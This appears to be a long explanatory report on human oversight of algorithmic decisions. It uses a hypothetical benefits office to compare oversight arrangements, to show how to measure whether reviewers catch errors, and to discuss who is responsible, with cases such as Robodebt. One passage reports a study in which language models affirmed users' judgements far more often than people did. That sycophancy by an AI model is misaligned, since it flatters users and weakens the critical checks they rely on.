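An organisation that cannot find or train one person who understands a whole system can divide the work of overseeing it. It can assign different people to watch individual decisions, overall performance and legal compliance. It can also have independent specialists test the model, make a senior manager personally responsible for it, or seek public approval before anyone uses it. Most organisations will need to combine these measures, because each leaves a gap. For example, specialists who find that a model is failing may lack the power to stop it, and a senior manager who could stop it may have no evidence of the failure.

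### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues developed their framework at a 2025 seminar of researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. They separate the task, here deciding claims with the model's help, from overseeing it. Overseers monitor the task, assess the risk, decide whether to act, intervene if necessary and then watch what happens.

This loop runs separately in each layer of oversight: real-time (single outputs), systemic (figures from many cases) and compliance (laws and contracts). Overseers who find a problem they cannot fix pass it to another layer. For example, a caseworker who keeps seeing the same wrong refusal reports it to the head of service, who can press the provider to retrain the model.

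Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for documenting all this. It starts with the task itself, which the benefits office might describe as follows:

| Component | Benefits office |
|---|---|
| Task | Decide 10,000 claims a year correctly and on time. The main risks are wrong refusals and wrong payments |
| AI system | An outside provider's statistical model, which uses figures such as income and savings to label claims "pay" or "refuse". It never receives claimants' letters and is often wrong about self-employed people |
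| People | Five caseworkers, who know the benefit rules, want to decide fairly and clear their files, and can override any label. Claimants, who can appeal |
| Organisation | Caseworkers report to the head of service. Benefit law, processing targets and the provider's contract limit what they can do |

The office then describes the oversight, separately for each layer:

| Component | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
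|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stop a wrong label from affecting a claimant | Find the groups and conditions in which the model fails | Make sure the office and provider meet their legal duties |
| People and authority | Caseworkers, who can override one label | The head of service, who can suspend the model | A lawyer, who can require a correction |
| Technology | The claim file, with warnings about known faults | A monthly report of error rates by group | A log of outputs, overrides and model versions |
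| Organisation | Caseworkers report patterns to the head of service | The head of service meets the provider's engineer monthly | The lawyer reports to the head of service's superior |
| Monitor | Compare the label with the file, on every claim | Review checked samples, overrides and appeals every month | Read complaints as they arrive and check records every quarter |
| Assess risk | How badly would a mistake hurt this claimant? | How many people does the fault affect, and who are they? | Has anyone breached a duty, and is the breach continuing? |
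| Decide | Follow the file if it contradicts the label, and ask a colleague if unsure | Suspend the model for any group where caseworkers do better without it | Follow a written procedure for breaches |
| Intervene | Override the label and record why | Suspend the model, change the work or demand a fix | Reopen cases or enforce the contract |

Filling in the template can show where people are relying on each other to act. When Gaube and colleagues applied it to hiring, they found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The benefits office has a similar weakness. If caseworkers correct most wrong labels on self-employed claims without reporting them, the head of service will see few wrong decisions and may conclude that the model is working. The monthly report therefore has to count the model's wrong labels as well as the office's wrong decisions, and the template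 should name one person to compile the report.

Gaube and colleagues also applied the template to air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These exercises suggest that people can use it, but they did not test whether it prevents harm. An office could fill in every box and still give its caseworkers too little time to read the files. Real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which several AI agents interact. Gaube and colleagues suggest that such systems may need limits built in before anyone uses them.

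### Independent checks, as in banks

Three US banking regulators issued new guidance on checking statistical models on 17 April 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) divides validation, the process of finding out whether a model performs as expected, into three parts:

- Validators assess whether the model is conceptually sound by examining its design, assumptions and data. At the benefits office, they would ask why it predicts past decisions instead of entitlement.
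- They compare its outputs with what actually happened.
- They keep monitoring it in case changes in the bank's clients, products or markets make it less reliable.

Validators do not always have to follow the model's computation. The regulators accept that, for some models, comparing the results with another model's or using measures of interpretability is more practical than evaluating the underlying theory.

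The second part is harder for a benefits office than for a bank, which eventually learns whether a borrower repaid a loan. If checking a label takes an hour, checking a random 200 of the 800 self-employed claims would take 200 hours and give the model's error rate to within about five percentage points.

Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. If they urgently need it sooner, the regulators recommend that they tell users about its limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely until validation is complete.

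The regulators also call for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis of a model by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. An analyst who reports to the manager who bought the model is not independent. A consultant may be expert and independent, but has no standing if the office can ignore the report.

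The regulators care more about how rigorous a review is than about how the bank organises its risk department. A benefits office could therefore hire a statistician from a university or share one with neighbouring offices, as long as the head of service must answer the findings in writing. The provider may refuse to disclose its code or data. Banks face the same problem with models they buy, and the regulators still advise them to learn about the design, development data and performance, and to monitor the results themselves.

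However, specialists are expensive, and the guidance is mainly for banks with more than \$30 billion in assets. Validation also concentrates on the model, but the regulators acknowledge that a sound model can be risky if people misuse it. A benefits office would therefore have to test its caseworkers too.

The guidance covers statistical models like the benefits office's, but not simple rule-based software, generative AI or agentic AI. An office that used a language model could borrow the method but would have no official guidance on how to apply it. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators expect to request information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones. The guidance is not binding. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they may act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

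### A senior manager who answers personally

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named people in financial firms responsible for parts of the business. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, regulators can take action against a senior manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach of the rules. Doyle Clayton, another law firm, says the Financial Conduct Authority has to prove this failure. The test is what a reasonable senior manager with the same role, responsibilities and knowledge would have done.

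The test does not expressly require a manager to know how a model computes its outputs. Lawyers are less sure how much a manager does have to know. HCR Law leaves open whether it is enough to understand a tool's general premise and features. The test takes account of the manager's knowledge, which might tempt some managers to learn as little as possible. That would be risky, since a reasonable person in the same job would presumably ask how often the model is wrong.

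In January 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance on this by the end of the year, including the level of assurance it expects from senior managers. Ropes & Gray, which describes the recommendation, says the FCA does not intend to introduce rules specifically for AI.

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that the findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). In late November the FCA set out its expectations for firms and technology companies in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), it reminded firms that regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers.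 A manager therefore cannot pass those obligations to a system that acts by itself, and must still decide which precautions are reasonable.

A bill introduced in May 2026 would let firms notify the FCA of senior appointments instead of seeking approval first, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). It would also repeal detailed legal requirements for the statements that record each manager's responsibilities.

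The regime does not cover a benefits office, but the office could easily copy its main idea. A one-page statement could make the head of service responsible for obtaining error rates, giving caseworkers enough time and suspending the model when it fails. This would give one person a strong reason to ask awkward questions, but also a reason to collect reassuring documents, and it would not produce any evidence about the model. If the head of service cannot get the error rates or suspend the model, the statement's main effect is to assign blame in advance.

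### Public approval before use

Green thinks governments rely too much on individual overseers. Green surveyed 41 policies, including laws, proposed laws and official guidance, as well as manuals and court cases about American risk-assessment tools. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, so an agency may be able to avoid the restriction by adding a reviewer. Some policies are stricter. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI, and Washington State permits certain government uses of facial recognition only if people meaningfully review high-impact decisions.

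Few of the policies cited evidence that human oversight achieves its aims. Those that cited research on how people work with algorithms usually included reservations about it. Green argues that because people mostly lack the ability these policies assume, the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility for the harm onto junior staff.

Green's alternative, "institutional oversight", has two stages. First, an agency must justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that the proposed human oversight works. The agency should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, suits the decision badly or is untrustworthy, however many people review its outputs. Second, the agency publishes its justification, which the public must review and approve before the agency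 can use the algorithm. Green does not want to ban government algorithms or let them run without people.

The main advantage of this proposal is that the head of service learns what the model predicts before buying it. If it predicts past decisions, they can still refuse to buy it, but they have fewer options once the contract is signed and caseworkers depend on the labels.

Gathering the evidence would cost money, and a thorough justification can involve a lot of work. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn the EU AI Act's main technical requirements for hiring systems into a checklist of 94 items and 488 questions. Providers would answer most of the questions, but a small public office would struggle even to read the answers.

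Delay can also hurt people. Suppose the model would help caseworkers make 100 fewer wrong decisions a year. A six-month review would then leave about 50 people with avoidable wrong decisions. But the office can't know whether the model would bring that improvement without testing it, and it can do much of the testing on old claims during the review.

Two other difficulties are harder to solve. Providers may retrain a model every month, and an agency cannot hold a public review each time, so it would need to agree in advance which changes require new approval. Public approval also doesn't guarantee fairness, because voters might approve a model that catches fraud but wrongly refuses people in a small, unpopular group.

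An office can adopt part of the proposal without waiting for a law. Any manager who wants to buy a model could write a short justification, which the office would publish and send to claimants' organisations for comment. The amount of evidence should depend on how much a mistake would harm people, so a tool that sorts incoming post would need much less than one that recommends refusals.

### The people around the system

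The arrangements so far assign duties, but people with clear duties may still not talk to each other. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people their decisions affect. On this view, expertise develops as people work together and can't simply be applied anywhere, so a caseworker who is good at spotting doubtful claims in a busy team may become worse at it when working alone with a model.

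Banks worries that AI will discourage professionals from consulting colleagues, because a score or a well-written answer looks certain. Language models may also be too agreeable. Banks cites a study in which leading models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that affirmed them. A caseworker who asks a language model to check a refusal may therefore get less criticism than they would from a colleague.

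Banks's essay argues for better relationships but does not test whether they lead overseers to catch more errors. Good relationships can also hide problems, as they did between the Dutch police managers and the intelligence officers who quietly replaced the algorithm's predictions. Still, the essay draws attention to relationships, which are missing from organisation charts and from the registers in which some governments list their algorithms.

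*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines one such register in an unnamed Dutch city. It focuses on Avola, a rule-based tool that helps caseworkers assess whether people are eligible for welfare benefits. The eight participants were four municipal staff, two people from an ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations.

The register named the laws behind Avola, described its data and the complaints procedure, and stressed that caseworkers had the final say. It left out their working conditions, such as how much time they had and what happened if they disagreed with the tool. It recorded that the city had assessed the risks to data protection and fundamental rights, but not the findings. When de Troya and colleagues obtained the fundamental rights assessment, they learned that the city did not track error metrics. When asked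 which metrics it used, the city had answered that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

De Troya and colleagues found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's fundamental rights, and they did not interview its developers, who may have tested it thoroughly. But readers of the register could not tell how a complaint might lead to a correction. Complaints went back to the responsible caseworker. Incident reports went to the developer, but it was unclear whether they covered wrong decisions or only technical faults. If nobody compares the complaints, a badly coded rule could wrongly refuse dozens of people while each caseworker sees only one or two of them.

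A register can still be useful to the organisation that compiles it. De Troya and colleagues cite research suggesting that it prompts officials to take stock of their algorithms and risks, but they also warn that the paperwork burdens public bodies already short of money. The benefits office could keep its entry short but include the measured error rate and the name of the person who passes patterns of complaints to the provider, both of which were missing in the Dutch case.

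### What every arrangement needs

Any arrangement needs at least time, access to evidence, authority to stop the system and a way for reviewers to reach developers. Gaube and colleagues list much of this among their preconditions for monitoring and intervening. Adding another overseer or committee will not make up for the lack of any of these four.

Someone needs the authority to suspend the model without permission from the provider or the manager who bought it, and a deputy needs that authority when that person is away. Suspending the model will slow payments, so the head of service will face pressure to wait for more evidence. It helps to agree in advance what error rate would justify suspending the model, and to keep enough trained caseworkers to decide claims without it.

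Time is the easiest of the four to calculate. If a proper review takes 30 minutes, caseworkers need 5,000 hours a year to review 10,000 claims. If the office's targets allow only 10 minutes per claim, caseworkers have 1,667 hours and cannot review most of the files properly, whatever authority they have. The head of service then has to find more staff or treat many of the decisions as automated.

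The evidence should include the model's original labels, its error rates by group, and notice of every change to it. Some providers may be unable to supply all of this. Punzi and colleagues explain that the AI Act entitles a company building a high-risk system on someone else's general-purpose model to only high-level documentation, while regulators can obtain much more. Under the Act, the two companies should fill the gap with a written agreement. Before signing its own contract, a benefits office buying a product based on a language model should ask to see what that agreement covers, particularly whether the model's developer must announce updates.

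Caseworkers also need a way to report suspected faults to someone who can correct the model. Making a report, with the claim attached, should take a minute or two. One person should combine similar reports and send them to a named engineer, who should have a deadline for replying. Caseworkers should see the reply, or they will probably stop reporting. The office can test this process by reporting a known fault and timing the reply. The office decides about 385 claims in two weeks, so if the engineer takes that long, the head of service should suspend the affected labels in the meantime.

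## Testing whether reviewers catch the system's errors

Even if an office gives its reviewers time, evidence, authority and a way to reach the developers, it may not know whether their reviews improve decisions. The EDPS calls human oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. To check this, an office has to measure both the detection rate and the false override rate, because reviewers who catch many errors may also overturn many correct outputs.

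### When review reduces errors

Caseworkers at the benefits office choose between "pay" and "refuse", so overriding a wrong label always corrects it and overriding a correct label always creates an error. Let *e* be the share of the model's labels that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false override rate. For each claim, review removes *d* × *e* errors on average and adds *f* × (1 − *e*). It therefore reduces errors only if

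*d* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose the model is wrong about 5% of the office's 10,000 claims, and caseworkers override 40% of the wrong labels and 3% of the correct ones. They correct 200 of the 500 errors, leaving 300, but they also override 285 of the 9,500 correct labels, so the office makes 585 wrong decisions. It would have made 85 fewer by following the model every time.

With these figures, reviewers with a false override rate of 3% introduce more errors than they correct, because there are 19 correct labels for every wrong one. Review breaks even at a false override rate of about 2.1%. If the provider improves the model until only 1% of its labels are wrong, the break-even rate falls to about 0.4%.

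| Share of labels that are wrong | Break-even false override rate if caseworkers catch 40% of errors | If they catch 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 5.7% | 11.4% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

In the earlier examples, the model was wrong about 12.5% of the 800 self-employed claimants and 2% of the other 9,200. If caseworkers catch 40% of the model's errors and override 3% of its correct labels, errors on self-employed claims would fall from 100 to 81, but errors on the other claims would rise from 184 to about 381. The office would make fewer errors if its caseworkers concentrated their scepticism on the self-employed claims.

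When there are only two possible decisions, the formula means that review reduces errors if more than half of the overrides are right. In the first example, caseworkers overrode 485 labels, and 200 of those overrides, or 41%, were right. The office can estimate this share without knowing the model's error rate by having someone carefully decide a random sample of the overridden claims again. A sample of 200 would give the share to within about seven percentage points.

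An office that finds most of its overrides are wrong should not simply stop reviewing, because in the UK its decisions would then count as solely automated and it would have to give claimants the Article 22C safeguards. It could have a second caseworker check each override before it takes effect. If the second caseworker upheld 90% of the right overrides and stopped 70% of the wrong ones, errors would fall from 585 to about 406. The 485 extra reviews would take about 243 hours a year at 30 minutes each. But caseworkers may override less if every override needs a colleague's approval, so the office should also send some accepted labels for a second look.

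### Weighing wrong refusals against wrong payments

Counting errors treats a wrong refusal and a wrong payment as equally bad. But a wrong refusal can leave someone unable to pay the rent, while a wrong payment costs public money and may leave the claimant in debt if the office asks for the money back.

Suppose half of the model's 500 wrong labels are "refuse" and half are "pay", and the head of service considers a wrong refusal three times as harmful as a wrong payment. Lenient caseworkers correct 160 wrong refusals and 40 wrong payments, but they also turn 270 correct refusals into payments and 15 correct payments into refusals. For strict caseworkers, the figures for refusals and payments are swapped.

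| Arrangement | Wrong refusals | Wrong payments | Total errors | Harm, counting each wrong refusal as three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 250 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Lenient caseworkers | 105 | 480 | 585 | 795 |
| Strict caseworkers | 480 | 105 | 585 | 1,545 |

Lenient review makes more errors than the model alone but does less harm. It is worthwhile if a wrong refusal is more than about 1.6 times as harmful as a wrong payment. Strict review makes the same number of errors and does far more harm. An office could easily make its caseworkers strict by accident, for example by requiring them to explain every payment that goes against a "refuse" label.

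The head of service should choose the weight before seeing any results and record the reasons. Otherwise they would be tempted to pick a weight that justifies the existing arrangement. If reasonable people would put the weight anywhere between two and five, the office can calculate the result using both two and five and see whether the conclusion changes.

### Comparing the combination with each part

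The formula compares human review with the model working alone. Managers are more likely to compare review with how the office performed before it had a model, which can lead to a different conclusion. If caseworkers used to get 8% of claims wrong, they made 800 errors a year. With the model they make 585, which looks like a success, although the model alone would have made 500.

Experiments have found the same pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Wilson and colleagues cite its finding that the combination did worse on average than the better of people or AI alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, although the combination outperformed people alone by 0.64. The losses were in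 decision tasks, such as deciding a benefit claim, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. They used AI agents to find experiments and extract the figures, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People working with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The second figure is based on only 171 results because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone.

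Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people alone, which is compatible with the laboratory finding that explanations can lead people to accept more correct advice without catching more errors. Both results are exploratory, so neither shows what caused the improvement. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

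Results varied so much between experiments that the benefits office cannot use the averages to predict how its own caseworkers will do. It can find out by testing the caseworkers alone, the model alone and the two together on old claims whose correct answers it has established. Expecting the combination to outperform both the caseworkers and the model may be too much to ask, as Gaube and colleagues regard this as the most demanding form of effective oversight. The less demanding forms are catching errors and taking over when the system fails. If an office keeps its reviewers mainly to take over, it should test whether they can do so.

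### Why the override rate misleads

How often reviewers override the system is the easiest figure to collect, but it does not show whether the overrides were right. The benefits office's 485 overrides would leave 15 errors if all of them were right and 985 if all of them were wrong.

A low override rate can have many explanations. One example comes from Poland's job centres, where advisers could change the category, or "profile", that an algorithm gave each unemployed person. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that staff changed only 0.58% of these profiles.

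Changing a profile took time and attracted attention. Staff had to type a justification, and a highlighted warning told them that the software recorded every change. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes. The questionnaire had 24 questions, eight of which the software answered from existing records. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Still, 49.3% of staff had changed a profile at least once, so many evidently knew how to do it.

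Staff could also influence the result before the algorithm calculated it. They chose most of the answers from fixed lists that the unemployed person could not see. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one adviser entered "too much competition" for homeless people whose main problem seemed to be the lack of an address. If the adviser then accepted the profile, the case did not count as an override.

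Staff rarely overrode the profiling system, but many job centres were dissatisfied with it. According to AlgorithmWatch, 44% of job centres said in a government evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. The national override rate also averages together offices that treated the computer's answer as final and offices that treated it as one part of a broader assessment.

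Nobody could have calculated a detection rate for the Polish system, because the law did not define who belonged in which profile. The criteria existed only in the algorithm, so there was no independent standard for judging whether a profile was wrong. An organisation in this position has to define what counts as a correct decision before it can test its reviewers. The benefits office can use the benefit rules for this, at least for claims that do not depend heavily on discretion.

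### Measuring detection with seeded errors

Real errors are usually so rare that using them to measure the detection rate takes many hours. If 5% of the model's labels are wrong, someone has to check about 1,240 claims to find 62 errors, which takes 1,240 hours at an hour per claim. If 1% are wrong, it takes 6,200 hours. The office can avoid this search by placing known wrong outputs, called seeded errors, among a reviewer's ordinary cases.

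The number of seeded errors it needs depends on the detection rate it expects, *p*, and the margin of error it will accept, *m*. For 95% confidence, the usual approximation is

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

To measure a detection rate near 80% to within 10 percentage points, the office needs 3.84 × 0.16 ÷ 0.01, or about 62 seeded errors. If the rate is nearer 40%, it needs 93. For a rate near 80%, halving the margin to five points raises the number from 62 to 246. The formula treats each seeded error as a separate test, so the true uncertainty will be larger if the five caseworkers differ greatly in skill.

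With 62 seeded errors, each caseworker would see about 12. An individual's detection rate would then have a margin of error of about 23 percentage points, which is far too wide to rank caseworkers or to justify disciplining one.

The seeded errors should be as hard to spot as the model's real ones, so the office should use claims that the model really got wrong. If it reversed the labels on random old claims instead, many would be simple claims with an obviously wrong answer, and caseworkers would seem better at catching errors than they are. Appeals are a good source of wrong refusals, but the office will have to check samples of paid claims to find wrong payments. It should report the detection rates for wrong refusals and wrong payments separately. With 31 errors of each kind, each rate has a margin of error of about 14 points.

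Reviewers who are good at catching one kind of error may miss another. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A caseworker who would notice a misread payslip might still accept a discriminatory refusal. The office could test for this with pairs of claims that differ only in, say, the claimant's nationality.

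Timing also matters, because if the office put all 62 seeded errors into one month, more than 11% of that month's labels would be wrong instead of the usual 5%, and caseworkers might become unusually suspicious. Spread over a year, the seeded errors come to about one per caseworker per month.

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe how hard it is to balance simple checklists, which may be ineffective, against empirical tests, which need a lot of resources. The EDPS (2026) says in a self-assessment checklist that oversight should be proportionate to the risk. On that principle, an office could use seeded errors only for its highest-risk systems and just check a sample of overrides for the others.

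The office should write down its plan before it starts testing reviewers. For tests of a system's accuracy, *Human review*, part of the ICO's audit guidance, advises organisations to document the sampling method and size, the target accuracy and the acceptable tolerance. The same details are worth recording here, along with what the office will do if reviewers miss the target.

### Protecting claimants during a test

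The office should never put a deliberately false label on a live claim. If caseworkers catch 40% of errors, they would accept about 37 of 62 false labels and wrongly refuse some real claimants. A colleague could intercept these decisions before they took effect, but the claimants would still have to wait, and the colleague might miss one.

Closed claims avoid most of this danger. They still need some safeguards:

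- Change names, dates and other identifying details, and confirm that the answer is still correct under the current rules.
- Flag the test claims where caseworkers cannot see it, so that the software does not send letters, make payments or alter anyone's record.
- Keep the test claims out of the office's statistics and out of any data the provider uses to retrain the model.
- Replace the contact details with the tester's. Otherwise a conscientious caseworker may phone a real person about a claim the office settled two years ago.
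- Allow time for the extra work. At 30 minutes each, 62 claims take 31 hours, which should not come out of the time for live claims.

Caseworkers should know that the office uses test claims and why, but not which claims are tests. Secret testing would probably damage their trust in the head of service once they found out, and they might then stop reporting doubts. The office should promise not to use the results to discipline caseworkers, and it should show them the errors they missed soon after the test.

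If caseworkers accept most of the refusals planted as a test in which the model counted two payslips in one month as a higher salary, they have probably accepted real refusals with the same error. The office should then search its recent refusals for that error and reopen the affected claims.

### Staff who resisted wrong scores

A software fault in the Allegheny Family Screening Tool let researchers study how staff responded to wrong scores in live cases, which they could not ethically have caused on purpose. After Allegheny County's child abuse hotline began using the tool in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score out of 20. For *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made.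 Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly correct.

The tool flagged the highest-risk reports for investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close one without investigating. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged reports, but only 57% of those the tool should not have flagged.

The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. Investigators later judged that more than half of the underestimated families they visited needed services, compared with 15% of the others in that range. So staff had apparently identified families who needed help, rather than just happening to agree with a score they never saw. They were worse at recognising scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

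Staff did take the tool into account. Before the county introduced it, they investigated 58% of the reports it would have flagged, and afterwards they investigated 71%.

They managed this without knowing how the tool had reached a score, which the screen showed without reasons or inputs. But staff had the details of the call, could look up the family's records themselves, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all this probably helped, and leave open whether staff who had only ever worked with the score would do as well.

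This is good evidence that reviewers can resist some errors without understanding the decision logic, but this fault was easier to resist because it corrupted the tool's copy of the data while the records that staff consulted remained correct. Staff would find it harder to resist errors in the tool's weights or in the records themselves. The percentages are also not detection and false override rates, because a correctly calculated score can still be a poor guide to whether a family needs investigating.

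Staff also seem to have resisted individual scores without realising that the tool had a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have spotted it if the screen had shown the inputs, although they might instead have trusted those figures and stopped checking the records. At the benefits office, the head of service could look for such faults by checking what the overridden claims have in common. If several overrides mention missing income, that would be a reason to check the data feed.

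### Warning signs between tests

An office that seeds about five errors a month will need a year to get a reliable detection rate. In the meantime, its ordinary records can suggest that review has become a formality:

- **Very short review times.** If a file takes 30 minutes to read and a caseworker regularly decides in three, the office should check which documents the caseworker opened. In 2015, 69% of the Polish profiling interviews lasted four minutes or less.
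- **Uniform reasons.** Dozens of refusals with the same sentence, or with wording copied from the model's explanation, suggest that caseworkers are not taking their reasons from the file. A standard template can have the same effect, so someone should compare a few of the reasons with the documents.
- **No escalations.** With around 500 wrong labels a year, five caseworkers should sometimes ask a colleague for help or report a suspected fault. If they never do, they may not be noticing errors, or they may have learned that nobody replies.
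- **The same override rate for every group.** Caseworkers who caught 40% of errors and overrode 3% of correct labels would override about 7.6% of labels on self-employed claims and 3.7% on the rest. Equal rates suggest that they are not responding to the model's errors.
- **No reaction to a known fault.** If the model still uses an old savings limit, for example, overrides of "refuse" should increase among the claimants it affects.

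Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so the head of service should read some of the files before drawing a conclusion. If several signs appear together, the office should bring forward the rest of the year's seeded errors, even though caseworkers may be more alert than usual. A low detection rate despite that alertness would be especially worrying.

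## Who answers when a wrong decision gets through

Even good reviewers miss some errors. If the benefits office's caseworkers caught 80% of the model's 500 wrong labels a year, they would still accept 100. When one of those decisions reaches a court or a newspaper, the caseworker's name is on the file. Inquiries into three public failures suggest that people well above the caseworkers often make the more important mistakes, and that many of these mistakes are failures to ask questions anyone could have asked.

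### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people can similarly protect the reputation of an automated system. When the system fails, the person nearest the failure takes the blame despite having had little control.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had chosen to keep the reactor running despite weeks of trouble from a clogged pipe that helped start the accident.

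Elish accepts that the operators made things worse but objects to blaming only them, because that leaves out the people who designed the control room and neglected the maintenance. Similarly, an investigator who blamed only the caseworker in the benefits office would miss the manager who allowed ten minutes for a file that needed 30.

The operator is not always blamed. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press and the lawsuits blamed the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the accidents became public only after months of investigation, and because the technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned. Wrong benefit decisions also tend to come to light slowly, which may give caseworkers some protection from blame.

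Elish wrote about public perceptions of blame, but lawyers have a similar worry about legal liability. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) observes that the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue without being the most culpable. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites the legal scholar Fink's warning that overseers under Article 14 of the AI Act could become "liability sponges" for failures they cannot realistically prevent.

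### If nobody had enough control

Excusing the caseworker may leave nobody to hold responsible. The provider's engineers can say they could not predict what a learned model would do with this claim, and the head of service can say they relied on the engineers and the caseworkers. Both may be telling the truth. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem a "responsibility gap" in 2004. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) explains that Matthias had in mind machines over which nobody has enough control to assume responsibility for what they do.

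One reply is that even if nobody controlled the output, someone usually controlled the conditions in which the decision was made. *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (Clyde, 2021) argues that reviewers get responsibility without power, and that the burden belongs with the executives and technologists who run the system and design the review. To be responsible for a particular wrong refusal, they only had to foresee that some refusals would be wrong and that a caseworker with ten minutes would miss them. This argument covers most ordinary failures, but not errors that competent testing could not have revealed.

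A second reply is that a person can have to answer for a decision without being to blame for it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) holds that a responsible person first owes an explanation and a justification, and becomes open to blame only if they can neither justify nor excuse what happened. If the model fails in a way nobody could have expected, the head of service still has to explain to claimants what the office knew and why it relied on the model. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, likewise treats the responsibility gap as several problems, so an office can provide public accountability even when no individual is culpable.

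Some philosophers, such as Peter Königs, argue that responsibility gaps need not be a problem. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that this makes no sense, because calling something a gap in responsibility already implies that people should mind. Champagne's argument settles little beyond the meaning of the words. Claimants have plenty of reason to care whether anyone was culpable, but less if they get their money back, an explanation, and evidence that the office has fixed the fault.

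Somebody could also agree in advance to be responsible, as a head of service does by accepting the post. *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?* considers whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI just by declaring that they do. Such a declaration would be fairer if it came with some power. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) requires the people who answer for outcomes to have something to lose and also room to decide, which someone in a moral crumple zone lacks.

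### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, looked for overpaid benefits by comparing the income people had reported with tax office records. The law based benefits on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave a total for a longer period, so the system divided that total evenly across the fortnights.

Suppose someone earned A\$26,000 between July and December, then lost their job and claimed benefits until June. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, that is A\$1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have kept earning while they claimed benefits. The system would then calculate a debt they did not owe.

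People who disputed a debt had to find payslips that could be years old. The government wrongfully recovered more than A\$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), or about A\$2,000 each. SBS links the scheme to multiple suicides. Elish worries that people may not use their legal rights if they believe they are at fault, and an official debt notice can easily create that belief.

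Ministers and the heads of their departments were formally responsible. Scott Morrison, as social services minister, took the proposal to cabinet in 2015. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not fit the law. The minister was initially advised that the plan needed new legislation, but the final proposal stated that it did not. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission into the scheme, concluded that Morrison had failed to make an obvious inquiry about this change. Morrison rejected the criticism.

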